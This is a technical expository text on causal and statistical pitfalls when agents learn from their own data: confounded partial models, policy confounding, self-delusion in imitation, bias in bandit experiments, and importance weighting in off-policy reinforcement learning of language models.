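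In the FuzzyBear example, an agent can visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability and then either hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Its best policy in the forest is to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, which gives an average reward of 0.5, so it should stay at home.

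Suppose the model predicts the reward from the sequence of actions alone and leaves out the bear. It then learns from past visits that ended in a hug, and the mix of bears in those visits depends on which bears the agent chose to hug. Writing s for the bear and π₀ for the agent's earlier policy, the model learns

P(r | forest, hug) = Σ_s [ P(s) π₀(hug|s) / Σ_s′ P(s′) π₀(hug|s′) ] P(r | s, hug).

To predict the effect of deciding to hug whatever turns up, it would need P(s) in place of the fraction in brackets. That gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. If the agent hugged teddy bears with probability t and grizzlies with probability g, the model's average is (t − 0.5g)/(t + g) instead, and its bias is

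(t − 0.5g)/(t + g) − 0.25 = 0.75 (t − g)/(t + g).

In this example, the better the agent's past policy, the more the model overestimates the value of hugging. If the agent hugged at random, t = g and the estimate is unbiased. If it chose correctly nine times in ten, the estimate is 0.85, and if it always chose correctly, the estimate is 1. The estimate exceeds the 0.6 for staying at home once the agent has hugged teddy bears more than 2.75 times as often as grizzlies.

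The clinic's doctors could make the same mistake with their own file. They saw how ill each patient was, but if they later study a copy without the severity column, they will find the same false effect of −0.20 as an outsider would. Observation-equivalence depends on what the learner sees, and the doctors would be learning without the severity information they had acted on.

Replacing the biased average with 0.25 would stop the agent from leaving home, but it would also undervalue the forest for an agent that can look at the bear before deciding. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model a variable v from inside the agent's own decision process, somewhere between what the agent observed and what it did. The agent computes v from its observations and then picks the action using v alone. All of the bear's influence on the action now passes through v, so adjusting for v blocks the back-door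 path. From experience, the model learns how often each v occurs and what reward follows each combination of v and action. The value of a new policy ψ in the forest is then

Σ_v P(v) Σₐ ψ(a|v) E[r | v, a].

One simple choice for v is the action the agent intended, which a random exploration step sometimes replaces. Suppose the intention is right nine times in ten. Hugging after an intention to hug is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, and hugging after an intention to run is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Always hugging is worth the average of the two, which is the correct 0.25. Following the intention is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Both are below 0.6, so the agent stays at home. The method needs exploration, because otherwise the agent would never hug after intending to run. The method resembles the trial in the previous section in which doctors write down their choice before a coin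 flip.

The repaired model still misses the best forest policy, whose value is 0.5, because its only information about the bear comes from an imperfect intention. Designers can use a more informative v, such as the agent's whole internal state, but the model must then predict something much more complicated. The model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, past actions and v. For any other policy, the agent must collect new data and retrain the model.

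In one experiment by Rezende and colleagues, an agent visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there 90% of the time. A learner then worked out a new policy using only a model of that experience. With the ordinary partial model, the learner predicted a reward above 0.6 but earned less than 0.6. With the repaired model, it earned the best possible reward and predicted it correctly. In another experiment, models learned a small version of Pac-Man from games played by a single policy, and planning with the ordinary partial model earned visibly lower scores. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the repaired model correctly predicted food in about half of its simulated visits, while the ordinary one predicted it too often.

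MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a partial model, did surprisingly well in these tests. Rezende and colleagues explain that its estimate for the first action is correct, because the average reward for entering the forest and then behaving as usual can be estimated without knowing which bear will appear. Likewise, the clinic's file gives the correct recovery rate for present practice, 0.64, even without data on severity. The bias begins with the second action, when the program evaluates departures from its usual behaviour. MuZero's search limits the effect of this bias because it gives weight to the first estimate and tends to avoid actions that the earlier policy rarely took.

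### Habits that hold only on the usual path

In the last example, a designer removed the bear, but a neural network can also drop an observation during training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how this happens when an agent's own policy makes one observation a substitute for another. The paper calls this *policy confounding*.

In their Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one and loses 0.1 for every step. It can always see its location, but it sees the signal only once and has to remember it. After some training, it settles on one path for green and another for purple. Its location along the path then shows which signal it saw, so the network can ignore the signal without losing any reward.

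Suau and colleagues define this with the do-operator. Let Φ(s) be the part of the full state s that the network keeps, R^π the reward under policy π, and a the action. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if a similar inequality holds for the next state. Here do(Φ(s)) means putting the agent in any state that matches Φ(s), whether or not its policy would lead there. Under the settled policy, an agent at the green goal always earns 1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone put it there regardless of the signal, it could earn 1 or lose 1.

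To test the idea, they trained agents in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in one with a patch of ice in the middle that pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. All the resulting routes were possible in the original maze. An agent that remembers the signal can recover, but one that relies on its location heads for the wrong goal.

One experiment compared two standard algorithms over ten runs each. PPO learns only from the actions of its current policy. Its score on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled into its habit. DQN also trains on a store of older experience, and it did well on both mazes when the store held 100,000 steps. With a store of 10,000 steps, its score on the ice fell, because the recent policies that filled the store were all nearly the same. Making the agent take a random action 10% of the time prevented the decline,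 even with the small store. Overriding 20% of PPO's actions at random also prevented its decline. In a second environment, where the agent has to fetch a key before going to a door, adding noise wasn't always enough.

These agents made all their own observations, so they satisfy observation-equivalence. The theorem still holds for them, but it compares actions *given* everything the agent observed, and the network stopped using some of those observations. Restoring the signal wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the agent never takes the lower path after a green signal, its recent records can't show what happens there, which is a failure of overlap. The habit also formed in a third, fully observable environment, where the agent's current observation contained everything it needed but PPO still learned to ignore the part that never varied on its usual route.

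Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds that a common technique reduces the problem. Algorithms such as PPO make an action more likely according to a score. The score can be Q, the total future reward that the action leads to on average. It can also be the *advantage*, which is Q minus the average value of all the states that look the same to the network. Researchers usually choose the advantage because it makes learning less noisy. Suau shows that it equals

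A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a|Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where P(s, a|Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur among all those that share Φ(s), and Q̃ is the average value of the others. A combination that occurs nearly every time therefore has an advantage close to zero.

Suau calculates this for the key-and-door task. Suppose the agent picks the best action 90% of the time and its network keeps only the location. In the cell next to the door, the agent almost always has the key. Moving towards the door with the key has a Q of 1 but an advantage of only 0.006. Doing so without the key has a Q of 0 and an advantage of −0.994. An algorithm that uses Q strengthens the habit of moving forward after every routine success, while one that uses the advantage makes very small updates after these successes and a large one after a rare failure.

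In all three environments, PPO agents trained on the advantage did well in both the original and modified versions, while those trained on Q did poorly in the modified ones. The benefit disappeared when the algorithm rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size. Suau suspects the rescaling explains PPO's earlier failures, since most versions of PPO do it by default. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in two of the environments but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

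The evidence comes from three small environments designed to expose the problem, and Suau does not claim that the advantage guarantees causal representations in general. The formula may not fully explain the results even in these environments. A heavy weight on a rare event helps only if the event occurs, and an agent that nearly always follows the best policy will almost never reach the door without the key. Agents trained on the advantage in the Frozen T-Maze also kept taking varied routes, which would by itself stop location from serving as a proxy for the signal.

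### Treating a guess as an expert's choice

In the next case, a model learns from an expert's actions and then acts itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

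The model's predictions about the expert are correct. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, since the expert is never wrong. Now suppose the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to its history as if the expert had made it, and updates in the same way. If θ is the box with the prize, the calculation is

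P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and would have done so for box 2 as well. But the choice was random, so it carries no information about θ. The right calculation treats it as an intervention:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2,

and the probability of finding the prize is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call the error *self-delusion*. It is the mistake that Johnston and colleagues avoid by giving options no probabilities.

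After the box is open and the model has observed the result o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ, a).

The two formulas differ by the factor P(a|θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. This factor belongs in the formula when the expert chose the action. When the model chose the action without knowing θ, only the result is evidence about θ.

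The correct answer depends on the causal order. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the player chose, the choice would determine θ, and the model would be right to predict a prize with certainty. The expert's records would look the same in both games, so the model can't learn the causal order from them.

Over many rounds, self-delusion can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model of this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should drop from 0.20 to 0.08, but it rises to 0.33 if the model counts its own pull as the expert's. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six and the failure divides them by three,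 so each losing pull doubles them.

In three simulated runs of 20 rounds each, a model that treated its own actions as if the expert had chosen them settled on a wrong arm twice. When it treated its actions as interventions in three other runs, it explored more and moved towards the best arm every time. Six short runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the arithmetic explains why they turned out this way.

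The same error can affect language models, which learn to predict the next word in text written by people who knew things that the text doesn't mention. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the following words from text that includes its guess. When a person names an author, the name is usually good evidence of who wrote the paper, so the model may continue as though Maxwell wrote it.

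A larger model or more human text wouldn't remove this error, because the prediction is already correct for text written by people. More informative observations would help. Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion has little effect when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For instance, if the user had supplied the paper's title page, the model would not have to guess.

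### Retraining on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The model takes an action, and the expert then says what they would have done at that point. Training raises the probability of the expert's answer, while the model's own action stays in the history. Over many games, the model learns that its own actions don't predict the expert's answers and so aren't evidence about θ.

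This requires an expert who knows θ and can answer during training. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a game with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from such recordings as an open problem that needs assumptions about the hidden factor.

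Douglas and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need the expert if it acts in the real environment and trains on the results. In the box game, 1,000 rounds of random choices yield about 500 prizes, and a model trained on those rounds correctly gives a prize a probability of 1/2. Schulte and Poupart's theorem implies this, because the choices in these records didn't depend on any information about θ that the learner lacks.

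However, adding the expert's records without labeling who acted biases the prediction. If the training set contains 1,000 rounds by the model and 1,000 by the expert, with 1,500 prizes in total, the model predicts 0.75. Even with 9,000 rounds of its own, it would predict 0.55. If each action were labeled with who chose it, the expert's records could stay in the training set without causing this bias.

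The results must also come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's retraining data includes its own text, the model will only confirm its delusions. Text that repeats the guess about Maxwell adds no new evidence about the author, however much of it there is. A later section on retraining after deployment covers this danger.

A model can also be wrong about its own later behaviour. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds pay 1. Starting with a heart pays 1 half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence pays 0. The best strategy is to play three diamonds. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, then acts by predicting what a winning player would do. Only a third of the winners began with a diamond, because most players who began that way later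 chose a heart and lost. The model therefore begins with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though after a diamond it would always play two more and win.

This error is called *predictor-policy incoherence*. The hidden cause is the player's identity, since a first diamond usually means that a random player is choosing. Retraining corrects the error gradually. The model wins 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its own games, and half of those wins begin with a diamond. After it trains on these games, it starts with a diamond half the time, then two-thirds and four-fifths of the time after the next two rounds. Each round doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond.

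Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit and removes self-delusion. They also trained Decision Transformers, sequence models that predict actions given a desired reward, on simple games with artificial data. Retraining these models on their own output reduced both problems. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why further training on a language model's own output makes it a more useful assistant. That is plausible, but such training changes many other things about a model, so even if the assistant improved, that wouldn't show that this mechanism was responsible.

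Retraining can also create the narrow experience that Suau and colleagues warn about. After ten rounds of retraining in the card game, 99.8% of the model's games begin with a diamond. If the payoff for hearts then rose to 1 and the payoff for diamonds fell, the model would have almost no recent evidence that hearts were now the better choice.

### What the agent has to keep

Schulte and Poupart's theorem still holds. If a learner adjusts for everything its earlier policy used, it can learn the effects of the actions it tried from its own records. But learning from its own experience isn't enough to make an agent safe. The model may use less information than the policy did, as with the bears, or its training data may come from someone who knew more, as with the boxes. Frozen T-Maze agents had the right information at the start, but stopped using it and stopped visiting the situations where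 it mattered.

A program has an advantage over a doctor here because it can record exactly how it made each choice. Suppose a program had followed the clinic's usual policy and saved the probability of treatment with each record. An analyst who lost the severity column could still use the saved probabilities to weight the records and get the correct value of 0.70 for treating everyone. Rezende and colleagues include these probabilities among the variables they suggest for repairing a partial model.

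Saving them wouldn't help if the program had settled into treating every severe patient and no mild ones, because overlap would fail. The program has to keep trying alternatives, but using earlier results to decide when to try them can bias simple averages, as the next section explains.

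## When data collection reacted to earlier results

Suppose a program chooses one of two drugs for each of the clinic's patients, sees the result and shifts towards the drug that has worked better so far. Even if it saves every propensity and bases its choices only on results in the file, each drug's recovery rate in the file will be too low on average. Researchers call such programs *bandit algorithms*, after the slot machine.

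### Three patients and two equal drugs

Suppose each drug cures half the patients who take it. The program gives drug A to one patient and drug B to another. If only one of them is cured, it gives a third patient the drug that worked. Otherwise, it chooses the third patient's drug by coin toss.

| First two results | Probability | Expected final average for drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Both cure | 0.25 | 0.875 |
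| Only A cures | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Only B cures | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither cures | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although the drug's true cure rate is 0.5. By symmetry, the same is true of drug B.

If drug A cures its first patient, it gets the third patient 75% of the time. If it does, its expected average falls from 1 to 0.75. If drug A fails with its first patient, it gets the third only 25% of the time. If it does, its expected average rises from 0 to 0.25. Later data therefore usually partly offset a lucky start, but usually don't offset an unlucky one.

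The individual results are not biased. Over 1,000 repetitions of this experiment, drug A would treat about 1,500 patients and cure about 750, which is half. The bias arises because each experiment divides its cures by a number of patients that depends on the results. An identity that Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, prove implies that

bias = −Cov(N, R̄) / E[N],

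where N is the number of patients who got the drug and R̄ is their average outcome. Here the covariance is 0.09375 and E[N] is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the bias is negative under general conditions, and point out that an adaptive clinical trial can therefore understate the effect of every treatment in it.

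This bias makes the average for a drug named in advance too low. Picking the highest-scoring policy causes a different bias, because the winner's score tends to be too high. In the three-patient trial, the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 0.6875, which is above the true value.

### What weighting by the propensities does

Weighting can't remove the bias from the three-patient trial, because a drug that is behind has no chance of getting the third patient, so overlap fails. Suppose instead that the leading drug gets the third patient with probability 0.9 and the other drug with probability 0.1. The expected value of drug A's sample average is now 0.45. The analyst can remove the remaining bias by importance-weighting the third patient's outcome and averaging the result with the drug's first outcome.

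This estimate is unbiased because the weighted third outcome has an expected value of 0.5 whatever happened earlier, and the analyst always divides by two. As before, though, large weights can produce impossible estimates, here a cure rate of up to 500%.

Adding patients makes such absurd estimates rarer, but the errors still don't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a trial of two identical options, whose outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first half of the trial, patients are split equally between the options. In the second half, 90% of patients get the option with the higher average so far.

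If an option leads halfway through, its later outcomes get a weight of 1.11 and its weighted estimate is fairly precise. If it trails, its later outcomes get a weight of 10 and the estimate is about twice as spread out. The distribution of estimates is a mixture of these two cases, with a long tail on the low side. About 4.3% of estimates fall more than 1.96 standard deviations below the truth and about 1.8% fall that far above it, while a bell curve would have 2.5% on each side.

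The distortion is mild here because no propensity falls below 0.1. Many bandit algorithms let the propensity of a losing option fall towards zero, which makes the tails heavier.

### Weights that steady the variance

Hadad and colleagues start from the doubly robust estimator described earlier. For an option a, each patient t contributes a score

Γₜ = m̂ₜ + (1[Aₜ = a] / eₜ)(Rₜ − m̂ₜ),

where eₜ is the option's propensity at that point, 1[Aₜ = a] is 1 if the patient got the option and 0 otherwise, and m̂ₜ is a prediction based only on earlier patients. Every score is unbiased given the past, even if the prediction is poor. However, its variance is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ, so the total variance depends on how the experiment happened to go. The *adaptively weighted* estimator therefore replaces the plain average with

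V̂ = Σ hₜΓₜ / Σ hₜ,

where each hₜ also depends only on the past.

The simplest choice is hₜ = √eₜ. A score's contribution to the variance of the numerator is then proportional to eₜ × 1/eₜ = 1, so it doesn't depend on the propensity. An outcome recorded at a propensity of 0.1 gets a weight of √0.1 × 10 ≈ 3.16 instead of 10.

For the trial in two halves, with 10,000 patients in total, the methods compare as follows:

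| Method | Bias | Standard error if the option led at half-time | Standard error if it trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | −0.0027 | 0.0120 | 0.0183 |
| Propensity weighting | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0245 |
| Adaptive weighting, hₜ = √eₜ | −0.0015 | 0.0121 | 0.0195 |

The adaptively weighted estimate still has a small bias, because its denominator depends on the results. But its error divided by its estimated standard error follows a bell curve in large samples, as a confidence interval requires. The sample average lacks this property, and a longer trial doesn't help, because the average's bias and standard error shrink at the same rate.

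Weights proportional to eₜ itself would give a smaller variance than the square-root weights, but keeping the variance steady would require accounting for future propensities. Hadad and colleagues approximate these weights with a "two-point" scheme. It averages two possible futures, one in which the option stays a favourite and one in which its propensity falls as fast as the design permits, according to the current probability that the option is best.

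The tests of these methods used simulated experiments with three options and up to 100,000 trials, each repeated 100,000 times. The options' true means were all 1 in one setting, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in another, and 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in a third. The algorithm was a version of *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. A floor of t^(−0.7)/3 at trial t kept every propensity above zero.

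Ordinary intervals around the sample average contained the true value much less often than they should when the options were equal or nearly equal. The doubly robust estimator with equal weights was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. Intervals from the adaptively weighted estimators contained the true value roughly as often as they should, even in the third setting, where the worst option got only about 50 of the 100,000 trials. The two-point scheme gave narrower intervals than the square-root weights.

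The sample average often had a smaller squared error than the adaptively weighted estimators, especially when the options differed a lot. Someone who needs only a best guess may therefore prefer the sample average, despite its bias. Adaptive weighting also requires known propensities that shrink more slowly than 1/t, which rules out the algorithms that abandon losing options fastest.

The bias can also distort the algorithm's choices, since Thompson sampling ordinarily uses sample averages to decide what to try next. Dimakopoulou, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference*, built the square-root weights into the algorithm. In 20 artificial problems and one based on data from a web service, their version lost less reward than the standard algorithms and needed fewer trials to identify the best option.

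### Regressions on adaptive data

An analyst may want to know how a drug's effect varies with age or severity, which usually calls for a regression. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the square-root idea to least squares, logistic regression and similar methods. They multiply each record's term in the fitting criterion by

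√(π_sta(Aₜ|Xₜ) / πₜ(Aₜ|Xₜ)),

where πₜ is the algorithm's policy at that point and π_sta is a fixed policy that the analyst chooses in advance, such as a coin toss. Squaring this factor gives an ordinary importance weight. A key term in the variance therefore depends on the fixed policy instead of the algorithm's changing one.

In simulations, Thompson sampling chose between two actions that were equally good in every context, with all propensities kept between 0.05 and 0.95. Without the weights, the nominal 90% confidence regions contained the true coefficients much less than 90% of the time, and more data didn't help. With the weights, coverage was reliable for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes. The weighted regions were also much smaller than those from two existing methods for linear models. One of those methods was safe but very conservative, and the other was sensitive to its settings.

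The theory assumes the regression model is correct. If the true relationship is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, the best-fitting line depends on which actions the algorithm chose in which contexts, so there is no single value for the interval to contain. The main result also requires propensities to stay above a fixed minimum.

### How large the bias gets

Sample averages can work well if the algorithm is *stable*. An algorithm is stable if the number of times it uses each option, divided by some number fixed in advance, approaches 1 as the experiment grows. An unstable algorithm choosing between two equally effective drugs might give one of them to most patients in one run and to few in the next. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) traces the condition to work by Lai and Wei in 1982 and applies it to algorithms that use context in a linear model. With a stable algorithm,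 ordinary confidence intervals are valid in large samples. Without stability or some other structure, they must widen by a factor of order √(d log T), where d is the number of features and T the number of decisions. For ten features and 10,000 decisions, that factor is about 10, ignoring constants.

Wang and colleagues calculate the bias for a stable family called *upper confidence bound* algorithms. These always choose the option with the highest value of

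average so far + f / √n,

where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option. The second term favours options with few trials, and f grows slowly over time. In UCB1, the standard version, f = √(2 log T) after T trials. If σ is the standard deviation of an option's outcomes, the expected error of its average, measured in standard errors, is approximately

- −(1 − 1/m)σ/f for each of m options tied for best;
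- −σ/f for an inferior option;
- close to zero for a single best option.

With UCB1, 1,000 trials, three tied options and σ = 0.99, the bias is about 0.18 standard errors. A one-sided test for whether an option's mean is below its true value then raises a false alarm about 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With ten times as many trials, the rate is still 6.6%. A test in the other direction raises too few false alarms, and in a two-sided test the two distortions cancel to a first approximation. These results for tests assume normally distributed outcomes.

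Wang and colleagues consider the tied case the most serious because the bias persists even when an option has thousands of records. For an inferior option, they see the small number of records as the main problem. But by their formula, after a given number of trials, an inferior option's bias, measured in standard errors, is larger than a tied option's, so an analyst shouldn't ignore it in a short experiment.

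A larger f reduces the bias but makes the algorithm try inferior options more often. The resulting loss of reward grows with f², so halving the bias roughly quadruples the loss.

Thompson sampling is not stable when options tie, and the formula doesn't cover it. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) studies modifications that would make ordinary confidence intervals valid, and *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) does the same for another family of algorithms. Both approaches help only if the analyst can still choose the algorithm that collects the data.

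### Simulating the experiment again

Upper confidence bound algorithms choose each treatment deterministically, so their propensities are all 0 or 1 and analysts can't use adaptive weighting. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, simulate the experiment instead. To test whether a drug's cure rate could be 0.5, the analyst sets it to 0.5 in a simulation, estimates the other drugs' rates from the data and runs the actual algorithm many times. If the drug's observed average lies outside the middle 95% of the simulated averages, she rejects 0.5. Her confidence interval consists of all the values she doesn't reject.

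She must set the other drugs' rates somewhat above their estimates, because using the estimates themselves doesn't guarantee the right error rate, even with two drugs. Cho and colleagues report correct coverage and intervals up to 50% narrower than those from existing methods, with the biggest gains for options the algorithm had rarely chosen. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses simulation to estimate the value of a whole policy, including one that keeps learning, and finds that standard off-policy methods often give intervals that are too narrow. For both methods, the analyst must be able to rerun the algorithm, which may be difficult if a company has since changed its software.

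### When to ignore the problem

The problem doesn't arise if the propensities never responded to outcomes. The clinic's doctors didn't change their policy as results came in, so the earlier methods apply unchanged. An analyst can also avoid the problem by using only data from a period when the propensities stayed fixed. In the trial in two halves, the first half alone gives a standard error of 0.0200, almost as low as the 0.0195 that adaptive weighting gives for a trailing option using all the data.

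Analysts can also usually ignore the problem safely when they want to know how good an option is, that option pulled clearly ahead early, and the experiment continued long afterwards. Hadad and colleagues warn against counting on this in advance, because the time an algorithm takes to settle on an option depends on the unknown gap between the options, and most adaptive experiments end soon after the algorithm settles. An ordinary two-sided interval should also be adequate when the algorithm is stable and there is plenty of data on each option.

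An analyst should use one of the corrected methods if the algorithm was Thompson sampling and the options performed similarly, or if she wants to know how good a discarded option was. The same applies to one-sided decisions, such as stopping a treatment because it seems not to work. Testing whether two drugs differ needs particular care, because the test starts by assuming they are equally good, and unstable algorithms cause the most trouble when options are tied.

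## Training language models on samples from an older policy

Like a bandit algorithm, a language model in reinforcement learning changes its policy as results come in. The model's context is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In each round of training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and an update changes the model's parameters to make tokens from high-scoring answers more likely and tokens from low-scoring ones less likely.

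*GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common version, compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (GRPO usually also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the scores.) The update follows

∇J = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ],

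where x is the prompt, y an answer, A its advantage, π the current model and J the average score. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of parameter change in which a quantity rises fastest. The average E runs over answers that the current model would write, but in practice the answers usually come from a slightly different model.

### Where the old samples come from

Language models are slow to generate answers, so developers reuse the answers in training. In the single-turn tests in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make 16 updates from each batch, and only the first update can use answers generated with the current parameters.

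Answers also vary in length, and a system that waits for the longest one leaves expensive chips idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating and training at the same time, so the model trains on answers from an earlier copy of itself (Song, Xu and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, 2026). *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay into the time spent generating an answer and the time the finished answer waits to be used. It finds that allowing older answers into training slows early learning.

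Even without any delay, the probabilities differ because one program, the inference engine, generates the answers quickly and another, the trainer, computes the updates. Both load the same parameters, but they round and add numbers differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks process the token.

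### Known probabilities, huge weights

The sampler, the copy of the model that writes the answers, uses only the prompt and its own earlier tokens, and it can record the probability of each token it draws. The trainer has all of this information, whereas the analyst at the clinic may have lacked some of what the doctors knew. Hidden confounding and self-delusion are therefore not the main problems here.

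The records still have to be accurate. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several ways the records can go wrong. Some samplers rule out unlikely tokens before drawing, so the reported probability may not be the one used to draw the token. Converting tokens to text and back can change the sequence. If the system discards answers because of their scores, or postpones long ones, then which answers are in the batch depends on the outcomes, and token probabilities alone can't correct for that.

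With accurate records, the main difficulty is the size and spread of the importance weights. An answer's weight is the product of its token ratios, ρₜ, where ρₜ is the current model's probability of token t divided by the sampler's. If every ratio in a 1,000-token answer is 1.01, the weight is about 21,000. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight is about 0.00004, which is nearly 500 million times smaller.

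The ratios usually fall on both sides of 1. If each is equally likely to be 0.99 or 1.01, independently of the others, the effective sample size is still about 90% of the number of answers. If each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1 instead, it falls to about one for every 21,000 answers.

### A weight for each token or for each answer

Most systems avoid the long product by weighting each token by its own ratio only, which introduces a bias. In the earlier example of the clinic with two decisions, always treating has a value of 0.74. If the analyst weights patients for late treatment only, she gets 0.66, because her estimate keeps the old policy's mix of mild and severe patients at step two. Likewise, weighting a token by its own ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but the text before and after it is still distributed as under the old model.

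Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove that, for a given answer, the gap between the token-weighted and answer-weighted updates is at most

|A| (e^D − 1) Σₜ ‖∇ log π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)‖, where D = Σₜ |log ρₜ|.

For 1,000 tokens, if every ratio differs from 1 by 0.1%, D is about 1 and the factor in brackets is 1.7. If every ratio is 1.01, the factor is about 21,000. The factor is only an upper limit, since ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in the actual product.

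Other methods accept further bias to reduce the variance:

| Method | Weight on a token | Bias it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | Treats old answers as if the current model had written them |
| Whole-answer ratio | ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T | None, but the variance can be enormous |
| Geometric mean | (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T)^(1/T) | Shrinks the correct weight towards 1, for example from 21,000 to 1.01 |
| Token ratio | ρₜ | Keeps the old mix of beginnings and endings |
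| Truncated token ratio | min(ρₜ, 2) | Also gives too little weight to tokens that the current model favours much more |
| Masked token ratio | ρₜ inside a fixed interval, otherwise 0 | Also ignores the tokens where the two models differ most |

Clipping in the PPO algorithm also depends on the advantage. PPO replaces ρₜA with the smaller of ρₜA and the same product with ρₜ limited to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token from a good answer has a ratio above 1.2, or one from a bad answer has a ratio below 0.8, it stops affecting the update. This prevents the model from changing too much based on old samples, but it also discards information about the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that no fixed range suits a batch of samples of mixed ages, because a narrow range discards reliable tokens and a wide one gives very stale tokens too much weight.

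### Three ways to tame the ratios

A fixed cap on the ratio affects mostly tokens that the model was unsure about. Yu and colleagues show this by writing the ratio between the trainer's probability p and the engine's probability q as

p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε,

where e^ε is the trainer's odds of the token divided by the engine's. Suppose the two programs disagree by a factor of two in the odds. For a token with p = 0.99, the ratio is only 1.01, while for a token with p = 0.1 it is 1.9. Yu and colleagues find that the typical size of ε hardly depends on p. Their *calibrated importance sampling* therefore caps e^ε instead, which limits the ratio to 1 + λ(1 − p). With their setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for the unsure token and 1.02 for the confident one.

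Three mixture-of-experts models were trained on school maths problems and tested on five maths benchmarks. Average accuracy for the smallest, Qwen1.5-MoE, was 28.9% before training, 31.0% after training without correction, 31.4% with a fixed cap of 2 and 34.8% with the calibrated cap. The calibrated cap also had the highest average on the other two models, but on each model it led the next-best of all the methods tested by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. With three runs per method, gaps that small could be chance. There is stronger evidence that a badly placed cap reduces accuracy. A fixed cap of 1.13, which truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated one, lowered accuracy to 8.9%, far below that of the untrained model.

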